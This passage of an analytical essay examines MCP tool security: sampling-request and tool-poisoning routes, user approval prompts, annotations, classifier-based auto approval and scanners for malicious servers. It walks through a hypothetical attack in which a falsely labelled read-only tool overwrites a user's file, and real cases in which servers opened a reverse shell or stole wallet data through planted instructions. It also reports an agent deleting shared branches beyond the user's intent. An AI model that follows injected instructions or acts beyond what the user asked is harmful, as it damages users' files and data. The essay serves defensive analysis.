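The new version also changes how a server asks for something. Previously, it could send the client a request of its own over an open connection. Model Context Protocol now forbids this. A server that needs the user's model has to ask in its reply to a request from the client, as Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* sets out. With a tool like Unit 42's summariser, this would work as follows:

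1. The model calls `code_summarizer`, and the client sends the call to the server.
2. The server replies that it needs more input. The reply contains a sampling request with the code, the instruction to summarise it and any hidden instruction.
3. The host passes the prompt to the model, ideally after showing it to the user.
4. The client repeats the original call with the model's answer attached, and the server returns its result.

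A server can now send a sampling request only as part of something the user or the agent started. But Unit 42's server made its request during a call that the user had prompted, so the same attack is still possible under the new procedure.

Existing hosts may also need few changes to keep supporting sampling. In the official Python library, the old type of request fails on a connection that uses the new version, but Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* explains that a sampling request inside a reply reaches the same code in the host as before. The official Ruby library answers such requests automatically once the host's developer has registered a function for them, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*. In this procedure, the user sees the prompt only if that function shows it.

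A server may send sampling requests only to clients that declare support for sampling, and it may offer the model tools in those requests only if the client separately declares support for that. A host can limit the model to text at step 3 by omitting the second declaration. That text can still enter the conversation in the tool's result, and the model may then act on it, as it did in the pirate experiment.

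The effect on each route is therefore limited:

| Route | Under the July 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Sampling request unrelated to any call | Closed |
| Sampling request during a call | Open in hosts that support sampling, until at least July 2027 |
| Instructions in a tool description | Open |
| Description changed after approval | Open |
| Instructions in a tool's result | Open |

Removing sampling altogether would stop servers from spending the user's money on hidden text, but it would do less to prevent covert tool calls. A summariser that uses its own model can still return a summary containing an instruction to write a file, and the user's model will read it.

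Other changes in the new version affect how clients learn about new descriptions, but don't make the descriptions trustworthy. Clients can now choose which change notices to receive, according to Model Context Protocol. They can also reuse a saved list of tools for a period that the server specifies. This reduces traffic, but the operator of a malicious server can specify a short period.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of such problems to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, answered that their software treats MCP servers as trusted, although deepset promised to make this clearer in its documentation. A report about changed descriptions in the official MCP software kit received the reply that protection should come from "host-side review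 of tool calls". In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user reviewing the call saw only a phone number and the word "Hi".

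## The case for asking the user, guided by what the server declares

In practice, reviewing tool calls in the host usually means asking the user. The main argument for this is that whether a call is harmful often depends on what the user wanted, which only the user knows. Emailing a contract to an outside address could be theft or exactly what the user asked for. A prompt before the call lets the user decide before the email is sent.

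Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case with no attacker. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a group of them, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A single question to the user would have settled which branches they meant, which inspecting the tool's code could not have done.

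Supporters of this view can argue for prompting users only before consequential actions, so their case doesn't depend on users studying a prompt for every call. The host must then be able to tell which actions are consequential. MCP offers annotations for this purpose, which are optional labels that a server uses to declare how each tool behaves.

### What the specification asks of hosts

The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This requirement is weaker than it looks, because the same page treats "must" as binding only when it is written in capital letters. The overview also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce the principle.

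The July 2026 chapter on tools in Model Context Protocol uses capitalized keywords mostly for recommendations. Under it, applications SHOULD make clear which tools the model can use, indicate when the model uses one, and "present confirmation prompts to the user for operations". Later in the chapter, they SHOULD ask for confirmation only on "sensitive operations", a term it does not define. Because these are all recommendations, a host can comply by asking before every call or only before deletions.

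Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Each host decides which servers to trust.

### What three hosts ask by default

Three widely used coding hosts had quite different defaults in late 2026, according to VS Code's guide to approvals, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Host | Who approves by default | When the user gets a prompt |
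|---|---|---|
| VS Code | The user | Before any action that no rule, saved approval or automatic decision already permits |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | The user | Before edits outside the project folder, network access, and calls to tools labelled destructive |
| Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans | A classifier (an AI model that allows or blocks each action) | After the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, or when Claude asks directly |

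VS Code's default setting is called "Manual permissions", but according to its security guidance, this setting does not prompt for every action. For example, common read-only terminal commands run automatically, while commands that delete files need approval. VS Code can also ask after a call, so that the user can check the result for hostile instructions before the model reads it.

Codex asks the user less often because it runs commands in a sandbox. By default, these commands can write only to the project folder and cannot use the network, so Codex lets the agent work without asking within those limits.

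Claude Code used to prompt users for approval before running commands or changing files. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on the plans in the table, except for users who had already chosen another default. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

### The four annotations

MCP has had four annotations for tool behaviour since March 2025. Each is either true or false. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains them in a March blog post, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, and suggests how a host might respond to each:

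| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Possible response if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | false | Skip the prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true | Check the result for untrusted content |

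The defaults are deliberately cautious. A host that follows them assumes that an unlabelled tool can destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. Developers therefore have a reason to label harmless tools, because users will otherwise get needless prompts. But many servers still have no labels, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The host Codex always requires approval for a tool labelled destructive, even if the server has also labelled it read-only. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* describes further settings that let a user block all of an app's destructive tools, or all its open-world tools, without prompting them.

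Vaughan points out that even when the four labels are accurate, none of them indicates whether a tool reads private data. A tool that returns the contents of a password file to the model changes nothing, so its author can honestly label it read-only. A host that skips prompts for read-only tools will then run it without asking the user.

### How a false label removes the prompt

In July 2026, Codex gained an approval mode called "writes", which runs tools labelled read-only without a prompt and asks the user about the rest. Unlabelled tools also need approval (Vaughan, 2026, *The Writes Mode*). The mode does not check whether a label is true, according to *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* (Vaughan, 2026).

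Suppose a malicious server offers a useful summariser and a second tool called `format_notes`, which overwrites whatever file the call names. The attack could go as follows:

1. The server labels `format_notes` as read-only, not destructive and not open-world. All it has to do is send three false values with the tool's description.
2. The user asks for a summary. The summariser returns one, along with an instruction to call `format_notes` on one of the user's settings files.
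3. The model follows the instruction and proposes the call.
4. Codex finds the read-only label and sends the call without asking.
5. The server overwrites the file.

If the server had sent no labels, Codex would have stopped at step 4 and asked the user, who could have seen that a request for a summary contained the path of a settings file, and refused. The false label removes this chance to object without changing what the tool can do.

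This example is hypothetical, but it requires only a server whose declarations are deliberately false and a model that follows the instruction, not a flaw in Codex. Vaughan recommends combining the mode with a list of approved servers and a sandbox.

### Are labels useful if nobody can trust them?

MCP's developers saw this problem when they first discussed annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought annotations would be very useful if they were reliable, but asked what a client could do with a label "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another participant in the review, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

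The developers compromised by calling all the annotations hints. Clients have to treat them as untrusted by default, but may rely on them more heavily when they have good reason to trust a particular server. A note in *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, part of the Model Context Protocol's official TypeScript library, is closer to Hosmer's position, because under it clients should never base decisions about using tools on annotations from untrusted servers.

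Hosmer's position does not make users less safe, because a host that ignores a label can fall back on the cautious default. It does add prompts for honest servers that the host has no reason to trust. A host can also adopt only part of the position, ignoring labels that would remove a prompt but heeding those that would add one, since a malicious server gains little by calling its own tool destructive.

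The March blog post argues that the labels are still worth using. A company that runs its own servers knows who wrote the labels, so it can reasonably skip prompts for its read-only tools. It can also require approval for every destructive tool, set other such rules, and check the labels against other information. For servers from strangers, Model Context Protocol's guidance is to treat the labels as informational at best and rely on sandboxes and network controls for actual guarantees.

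This division is sensible, but the post acknowledges that hosts rarely make it. Most treat a server as trusted once the user installs it. By that standard `postmark-mcp` was trusted, so the strict rule about untrusted annotations would not have protected anyone who installed it. The post adds that no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts, so users could not compare a label with the call they were asked to approve.

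### Proposals for new annotations

By March 2026, the MCP community had made five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. One, from GitHub and OpenAI, concerns trust and the sensitivity of data. The GitHub user kapil8811 submitted experimental code for it in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The code would let a server declare, for example, that a tool handles medical or financial data, where its inputs and outputs go, and how severe its outcome could be.

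Such labels would help a host detect risky combinations of tools, such as one that reads private email and another that posts to the web. But a malicious server could falsify these labels just as easily. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, raised a more basic objection to an early draft of another proposal. He said it was not clear what a client would do differently after receiving the new labels.

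In April, an interest group formed to consider the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* allows the group to make recommendations but not to change the specification. None of the proposals was on the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals in late November 2026.

They are unlikely to be in the next version either. Model Context Protocol (2026)'s November roadmap schedules that version for 30 March 2027, with a mid-January deadline for changes. The only annotation work among its listed priorities concerns a different kind, which marks the intended audience and priority of content and which the maintainers may deprecate. The roadmap allows unlisted work, but the four existing labels will probably remain the only standard ones for most of 2027.

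### Do people read the prompts?

Users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Sixty-two per cent of users had also at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not tire, also approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Testing whether users notice harmful requests requires showing them a request they should refuse.

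In one study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave its classifier the same commands.

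| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier blocked it | 137 |
| Only the classifier blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

The testers therefore stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

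This is strong evidence that a prompt alone is poor protection, but the exact figure may not hold in ordinary use. The testers had no files or projects of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful. The study also tested dangerous commands, and a malicious tool call with a misleading name might be harder to spot. The gap of 800 to 6 is too large to explain as chance, but Anthropic published the results to support its new default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

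Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

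### Approval by a classifier

Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the tools' results, which might contain hostile instructions. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a second stage examines them more carefully. The classifier checks calls to external tools, but not file reads or edits to files inside the project. A separate check scans tool results and warns the agent about suspected hostile instructions.

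When it introduced the system, Anthropic reported three tests:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but causes more misses. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. This supports asking the user, because the classifier lacked information about what the user wanted.

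*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, used tasks in which the user's general aim was clear but the limits of the permission were not. It found a much higher miss rate, which Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives as 81% across 128 scenarios, partly because file edits skip the classifier. The testers deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so this figure doesn't measure how often auto mode misses dangerous actions in everyday work. But the result suggests that the classifier is weakest where asking the user would be most useful.

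Anthropic has since improved the classifier. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the share of artificial attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, is optional and examines only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as leaving the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) tested it on artificial dangerous cases. It refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped its task, and 99.3% of those in which hostile instructions led the agent to run outside code, leak secrets or upload data.

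Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer typically also receives tool results, according to OpenAI's documentation. The results may clarify the reason for the agent's action, but they also expose the reviewer to text written by an attacker. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers misled it into approving commands, and they caution against treating it as a guarantee.

### Fewer and better prompts

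The best reply to the objection that users tire of approval prompts is that hosts ask too often and about the wrong things. If most prompts concern harmless actions, users learn to approve them without reading, and the dangerous one looks like all the others. Users would have a reason to read the prompts if hosts asked only when the answer mattered.

Trębacz and colleagues show how far a host can reduce the number. They illustrate OpenAI's internal use of Codex with 10,000 actions:

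- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went beyond it and would have interrupted the user in manual mode.
- Auto-review approved 713 of those 720 and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

The user thus gets three questions instead of 720, all about actions that the reviewer had already found too risky.

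Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to better questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. So they don't approve everything by reflex, although they may reject many plans for being poor rather than dangerous.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Fatigue made this worse but can't explain all of it, so showing fewer prompts is unlikely to be enough. The prompts also have to make the danger easy to recognise, for example by showing a file's full path or an email's recipient in plain words.

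A host that filters prompts also decides which actions the user is asked about. If Auto-review wrongly approves an action, no prompt appears, so the user can't catch the mistake before the action runs. The user is therefore a second check only on the actions that Auto-review refuses.

Saved approvals raise a similar problem. VS Code lets the user limit some approvals to one website, one folder or commands that start a certain way, which keeps the permission close to what the user saw. But the user can also approve all of a server's tools at once. In Codex, according to Vaughan, "Allow and remember" applies to the server and the tool's name for the rest of the session. A user who approves one email this way has in effect approved later emails to any address, including one supplied by an attacker. Saving the recipient along with the tool would add prompts, but only for emails to new recipients,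 which are the ones the user needs to check.

### What a prompt can and cannot reveal

Suppose that a host showed every argument in full and that the user read all of them. This would expose many covert calls, but it would do little about undeclared effects:

| Case | What the prompt would show | Could the user object? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's summariser leads the model to save a file | A call to `writeFile`, with the file's name and contents | Yes, because the user asked only for a summary |
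| A changed description redirects a WhatsApp message | An unfamiliar number and the user's chat history | Yes |
| `git_init` turns a folder of SSH keys into a repository | The path of the folder | Yes, if the user knows what the folder contains |
| `postmark-mcp` sends a blind copy of an email | The correct recipient, subject and text | No |
| A server starts malicious code when the host launches it | Nothing, because there is no tool call | No |

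A classifier that reviews tool calls has the same limitation. It can compare a call with the user's request more thoroughly than most people would, but it receives the call's arguments, not the code that will run on the server. It would have had no more reason than the user to block a correctly addressed email.

Annotations don't close this gap either, because the person who hid the effect also writes the labels. But a label such as `readOnlyHint` is a specific claim about the code, which someone with access to the code can check before users install the server. Stacklok (2026), a company that maintains a curated registry of MCP servers, proposes to do this, so that hosts could use labels verified by a reviewer to decide when to skip prompts.

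## The case for checking servers before they are used

Users can't inspect a tool's code at every call, but a registry or a company's security team can inspect it once, before anyone installs the server, and all users benefit. Although the blind copy in `postmark-mcp` never appeared in a tool call, anyone who read the source could see it on a single line.

To check servers before they are used, reviewers need automated tools that find undeclared effects in thousands of servers without too many false alarms. They also need some assurance that the code they approved is the code that later runs. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and found that signing, proof of a package's origin and automated malware review were largely absent.

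### Comparing a tool's description with its code

Shi and colleagues built a checker for what they call description-code inconsistency. A tool is inconsistent if at least one of two conditions holds:

- The function that the description claims differs from the function that the code performs.
- The code has undeclared effects, so *A* (its actual effects) is not contained in *D* (the disclosed ones).

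The first condition covers tools that promise too much, do something else or have a vague description. One tool described as a weather forecast actually looked up exchange rates. For the second condition, the researchers divide undeclared effects into three kinds:

| Undeclared effect | Real case |
|---|---|
| Lasting change to the system | A tool described as saving generated code to a file also makes the file executable |
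| Heavy use of resources | A tool described as returning a document's text also leaves JSON files on the disk |
| Leaked data | The converter for a "local PDF file" uploads the file to an outside service |

The boundaries between these kinds are loose, since leftover files are also a lasting change.

User approval may also depend on checking a tool's code. One tool for placing orders on an exchange was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders directly. If a host had relied on that description and skipped its own approval prompt, the user would not have been prompted.

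The checker, DCIChecker, works in four steps:

1. **Gather the code.** It starts from the function that handles the tool and follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and file deletions.
2. **Ask directly.** A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the description and the code and judges whether they are consistent.
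3. **Ask in reverse.** The same model judges whether they are inconsistent.
4. **Arbitrate.** If the two answers differ, a third prompt has the model weigh both explanations and decide.

Both questions are needed because the wording affects the model's answer. In a hand-labelled sample of 400 real tools, the direct question alone found only 47% of the inconsistent tools. The reverse question found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The two answers differed for 153 tools, and arbitration brought the share of correct alarms to 96%.

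DCIChecker doesn't run the tool or follow calls into outside libraries, so an author could hide an effect in a package that the server depends on.

### How common are undeclared effects?

Shi and colleagues collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, and 17,030 of the tools had a description to check. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of these (11.2%) as inconsistent, and 775 servers (35%) had at least one flagged tool.

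The most common problem among these tools, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that overstated what the code could do. Undeclared effects were the main problem in 24.8%, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8% of all those audited. The true share may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted each tool only under its main problem and some had several.

The audit also left out 2,170 tools that had no description. The `sendEmail` tool in `postmark-mcp` had no explanatory text, so an audit with the same rule would have skipped it. A registry could avoid this gap by refusing to list tools without a description.

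The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools accounted for 60% of all cases, so a registry could fix much of the problem by contacting a fairly small number of developers.

### Finding planted effects

To compare DCIChecker with other scanners, the researchers took 280 real tools with accurate descriptions and created a mismatched version of each. In 120 of these versions, the mismatch was an undeclared effect. The table shows how many each scanner flagged:

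| Scanner | Lasting change (of 40) | Heavy resource use (of 40) | Leaked data (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | 39 | 40 | 40 | 119 |
| MCPDiff | 26 | 2 | 38 | 66 |
| Bandit | 8 | 2 | 31 | 41 |
| Agent Scan | 12 | 9 | 5 | 26 |
| Semgrep | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| MCP-Shield | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

MCPDiff is an earlier tool with a similar purpose. Shi and colleagues found no version they could run, so they rebuilt it from its published description. Agent Scan and MCP-Shield scan MCP servers for security threats, and Bandit and Semgrep scan for risky code in general.

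The test favours DCIChecker, because the planted effects follow its own categories and most of the other scanners were built for a different purpose. The comparison also omits the other scanners' false alarms, so a scanner that flagged every network request would score well at detecting leaked data but be useless in practice. Still, the results show that a registry can't rely on an ordinary security scanner to find undeclared effects.

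### Testing the 97% figure

Shi and colleagues report that DCIChecker found 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in their hand-labelled sample, a recall of 97.46%. The sample had 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged, of which 192 were inconsistent, and 200 that it had passed, of which five were inconsistent.

In the full audit, however, DCIChecker passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. The sample therefore gives too little weight to the tools it passed, which is where the misses are. If the rates in the sample hold for the whole audit, the calculation is:

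1. 17,030 − 1,907 = 15,123 tools passed
2. 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 380 inconsistent tools missed
3. 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,830 inconsistent tools found
4. 1,830 ÷ (1,830 + 380) ≈ 83% recall

Five misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1.1% to 5.7%, which puts recall between 68% and 92%. At 83% recall, DCIChecker would still be a useful first filter, but it would miss about one inconsistent tool in six.

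Recall could be even lower for malicious tools. The researchers did not test DCIChecker on tools designed to deceive it, and most of the developers in the audit probably had no reason to deceive it.

### A larger but rougher survey

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, used MCPDiff to survey 10,240 servers. MCPDiff uses a language model to summarise what each server's code does and what its documentation describes. It then converts both summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how much of the code's functionality the documentation covers.

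| Match between code and documentation | Servers |
|---|---|
| Full | 5,303 |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 |
| Below 40% | 314 |

The last two groups make up 13.6% of the servers. The 35% in the other study is compatible with this figure because it includes every server with at least one inconsistent tool.

The two studies also used different descriptions. MCPDiff reads files such as the README, which developers write for people, while DCIChecker reads the tool descriptions that the model receives. One of MCPDiff's examples is `longport-mcp`, which connects an agent to a brokerage service. Its documentation didn't mention the functions for submitting and cancelling orders. A person deciding whether to install it could easily miss that it can trade, but the model might still receive an accurate description of each function.

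Li and colleagues did not test MCPDiff's accuracy. Shi and colleagues rebuilt it, and their version found 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools in their hand-labelled sample. The survey is therefore better evidence that mismatches are common than of their exact number.

The choice of marketplace seems to matter. On mcpmarket, 22% of servers fell into the two lowest groups, compared with 11% on MCP World. Popularity was a less consistent guide. None of the 19 servers with at least 10,000 GitHub stars was in the lowest group, but five were in the second lowest.

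### Running a server to see what it does

Ways to check a server include reading its code and running it in a test environment to watch what it does. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods in a detector called Connor, which is meant to find malicious servers rather than carelessly written ones.

Connor first checks the command that launches the server. It then works out each tool's purpose from its description, leaving out any instructions aimed at the model. Next, it writes realistic user requests for each tool and runs them in a simulated host. The agent uses Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers chose because attacks were most likely to succeed against it. After each step, another model checks whether the agent's actions and the code that ran fit the tool's purpose, and allows the step, issues a warning or blocks it.

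The researchers built 114 malicious servers for testing, added 20 from other projects, and collected 130 harmless ones for comparison.

| Detector | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of malicious servers found |
|---|---|---|
| Connor | 98.4% | 91.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 81.8% | 91.0% |
| MCPScan | 75.0% | 69.4% |
| MCP-Scan | 60.5% | 58.2% |

Connor missed 12 servers, nine of them among the 20 from other projects. Huang and colleagues point out that eight of those nine had goals Connor wasn't designed to detect, such as returning false information. Without those eight, Connor found 11 of the 12 remaining servers from other projects. This is encouraging, but 12 servers is a small sample.

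Without analysing the code, Connor found only 28.4% of the malicious servers. Much of the harmful behaviour was therefore not apparent from the tools' inputs and outputs, which are all that a host can show a user.

### Few malicious servers, many alarms

Huang and colleagues then ran the four detectors on 1,672 real servers from marketplaces:

| Detector | Alarms | Confirmed malicious servers |
|---|---|---|
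| Connor | 9 | 2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 165 | 2 |
| MCP-Scan | 212 | 0 |
| MCPScan | 577 | 2 |

On the marketplaces, only two of Connor's nine alarms were correct, compared with 98.4% of its alarms in the test. Yet it raised false alarms on just 0.4% of the marketplace servers, compared with 1.5% of the harmless test servers. Its alarms were less reliable on the marketplaces because malicious servers were very rare there, whereas about half of the test servers were malicious. With so few malicious servers to find, even a low rate of false alarms produced more false alarms than correct ones.

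A person could still investigate nine alarms, but hardly 577. The three detectors that found any malicious servers all found the same two, but they may all have missed others.

One of the two, `mcp-pdftool-plus`, opened a reverse shell when the agent used it to read a PDF. The other, `mcp-server-todo`, combined a covert call with an undeclared effect. When the agent listed the user's tasks, the result included an instruction to call the add-task tool, supposedly to diagnose an error. The add-task tool searched the computer for cryptocurrency wallets and sent their contents to the attacker. A user might well have approved the second call because adding a task sounds harmless.

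### Other evidence on scanners

Simple scanners look for fixed patterns, such as phrases typical of tool poisoning. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a Cisco scanner on 31 real servers into which they had inserted malicious changes. They used the scanner's pattern rules without its optional language-model analysis. It flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the others, so its alarms gave almost no information about whether an attack had taken effect. This comparison somewhat understates the scanner's accuracy, because the other sessions included some with a tampered server whose attack had not taken effect.

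The scanner did poorly for two reasons. It missed instructions that reworded a familiar attack, and 52 of the 82 malicious changes affected only the code, leaving the list of tools unchanged. No scanner that reads only descriptions could have found those 52.

Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for fixed patterns and found no tool poisoning. This suggests that crude copies of the published attacks are rare in the official registry, but it is little evidence about reworded ones.

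Kraishan also checked a sample of the scanner's other findings by hand. Of 42 reported command-injection flaws, only seven were real. Of 42 reported dependencies without a fixed version, which are much easier to recognise, 39 were real. A registry could reasonably block a server automatically for a dependency finding, but not for a command-injection finding.

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, compared how well scanners found accidental vulnerabilities, rather than malice, in 100 servers. Their own scanner, SCAN-MCP, was right in 124 of 150 reports, and AI-Infra-Guard in 70 of 191. Cisco's scanner, run in a mode that compares descriptions with code, produced only two reports, both false. If such mismatches were as common in this sample as Shi and colleagues found, it should have had more to report, although it may be designed to ignore harmless ones.

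Scanners for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, have a similar problem. In one test in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), Cisco's scanner flagged only 6.5% of malicious skills and 0.4% of harmless ones. Another scanner found more malicious skills but raised far more false alarms.

These results show that the choice of scanner matters a great deal, though they don't rule out automated review. The better scanners read the code and use a language model to judge whether it fits the tool's purpose, but an attacker can write code to mislead the model. Huang and colleagues found that AI-Infra-Guard sometimes dismissed malicious code as test code because of names containing the word "test".

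### Tools that are harmful only in combination

Reviewing each tool on its own can also miss harm that arises when an agent uses several tools together. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The first refuses dangerous commands, such as those that delete files. But an agent can use the second to write a script containing a forbidden command, then use the first to run the script.

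SCAN-MCP looks for such combinations by working out which tools can use another tool's output or the changes that tool leaves behind. It found 19 confirmed cases in nine of the 100 servers. None of the 19 caused the harm when the researchers ran only the last tool in the sequence.

SCAN-MCP covers only tools from the same server, but a user may install several servers from different developers. The operators of a public registry can't know which servers a particular user will combine, whereas a company's security team can review the whole set that its employees may use.

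### Fingerprints and signatures

A review is useful only if the user runs what the reviewer approved. The reviewer therefore records the approved package's fingerprint, or hash, and the host recalculates it before launching the server to check that it matches. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and finding another file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

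The same method works for tool descriptions. Understanding Data's *MCP Tool Poisoning* recommends storing a fingerprint of each approved description, checking it against the current description whenever the host loads the tools, and refusing or reviewing any description that has changed. The fingerprint should also cover the tool's name and input format, because the model reads those too.

The two kinds of fingerprint catch different changes:

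| Change after approval | Package fingerprint | Description fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| A new version adds a blind copy to the code, as in `postmark-mcp` | Detects it | Misses it |
| Unchanged local code sends a new description at the second launch | Misses it | Detects it |
| A remote server sends a new description | Not available to the host | Detects it |
| A remote operator changes only the code | Not available to the host | Misses it |

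A description fingerprint would also have missed the 52 changes that left the list of tools unchanged. A package fingerprint doesn't cover the outside libraries that a server downloads, unless the developer also specifies their versions and fingerprints.

A signature shows who published a package. The publisher creates it from the package's fingerprint and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If Postmark had signed its own software, hosts that required its signature would have rejected the imitation on npm. But a signature doesn't show that the code is harmless. The developer of `postmark-mcp` published both the clean and malicious versions, and could have signed both.

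Huang and colleagues mention ETDI, a proposed extension to MCP that would combine verified identities with tool definitions that a developer can't alter without issuing a new version. Kraishan found, however, that none of the official registry's 72,606 version records contained any tool definitions, so the registry can't be used to check whether a tool's description has changed.

### Servers that change or wait

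The main objection to checking servers beforehand is that approval can quickly go out of date. In the official registry, 8,900 servers had published more than one version. Kraishan found that 51.1% of them had changed their general description, packages or web address between versions. Among those that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

Many of these changes were surely trivial. Kraishan counts 40.6% of the servers as having changed "silently", meaning that a description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same, but this includes servers whose developers only reworded a sentence. The 370 servers that moved to a different host address under the same name are more worrying. Most had probably just switched providers, but neither the registry nor the user's client could distinguish such a move from a takeover.

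A server can also turn harmful without a new version, as the Deadbugz server did after its third tool call. A test run may not reveal this. Connor can miss malicious code that doesn't run during the test, as its developers acknowledge.

Reading the source is a better defence against this kind of delay. A counter that changes the server's behaviour after three calls is visible in the code even before it triggers. But a program can download its harmful part later, as the fake cryptocurrency servers did. In that case, a reviewer would find only the code that downloads and runs the harmful part, which should be reason enough to reject the server.

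### Checking again at every change

Supporters of checking beforehand can reply that approval should apply to one exact version, which the host keeps running until a new version passes the same review. Kraishan recommends that clients record the fingerprints of packages and the addresses of remote servers, and alert the user if any of these change. If a server moved to a new host address, the user would have to consent again.

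The automated part of these checks would be affordable. Connor's model use cost $48.60 for the 264 test servers, or about 18 cents each. At that price, checking all 72,606 versions in the official registry would cost roughly $13,000. If the marketplace results held for the registry, Connor would raise about 390 alarms, which a small team could investigate, compared with about 25,000 for MCPScan.

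These are rough estimates, and Connor can so far check only servers that run without special configuration. The researchers found just 1,802 of these among 13,526 servers. Many useful servers need a password or an account before they do anything, so a reviewer would have to set them up by hand.

Reviewing every version also delays security fixes. Users of Anthropic's Git server needed its updates to fix serious flaws, and a host that waited for a review would have kept running the vulnerable code. A registry could review urgent fixes first, but an attacker could present a malicious update as an urgent fix.

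The reply is much weaker for remote servers. The operator can change the code at any time without releasing a new version that would prompt another review. Even if the operator shows a reviewer the source, the reviewer can't confirm that the same code runs on the operator's machine. The server could also behave well for the reviewer and differently for other users.

Regular tests would help somewhat but would have to be frequent. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers reachable over the internet, measured a turnover of 41.6% in three days and cautions that its findings about particular servers may no longer hold. A registry can still verify who operates a remote server and whether its descriptions have changed, but it has to rely on the operator's account of what the code does with the user's data.

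## The case for restricting what a tool's process can reach

An operating system can block a program from opening a file or connecting to an address. If it blocks a tool's process from doing these things, the tool can't do them secretly, whatever its author declares.

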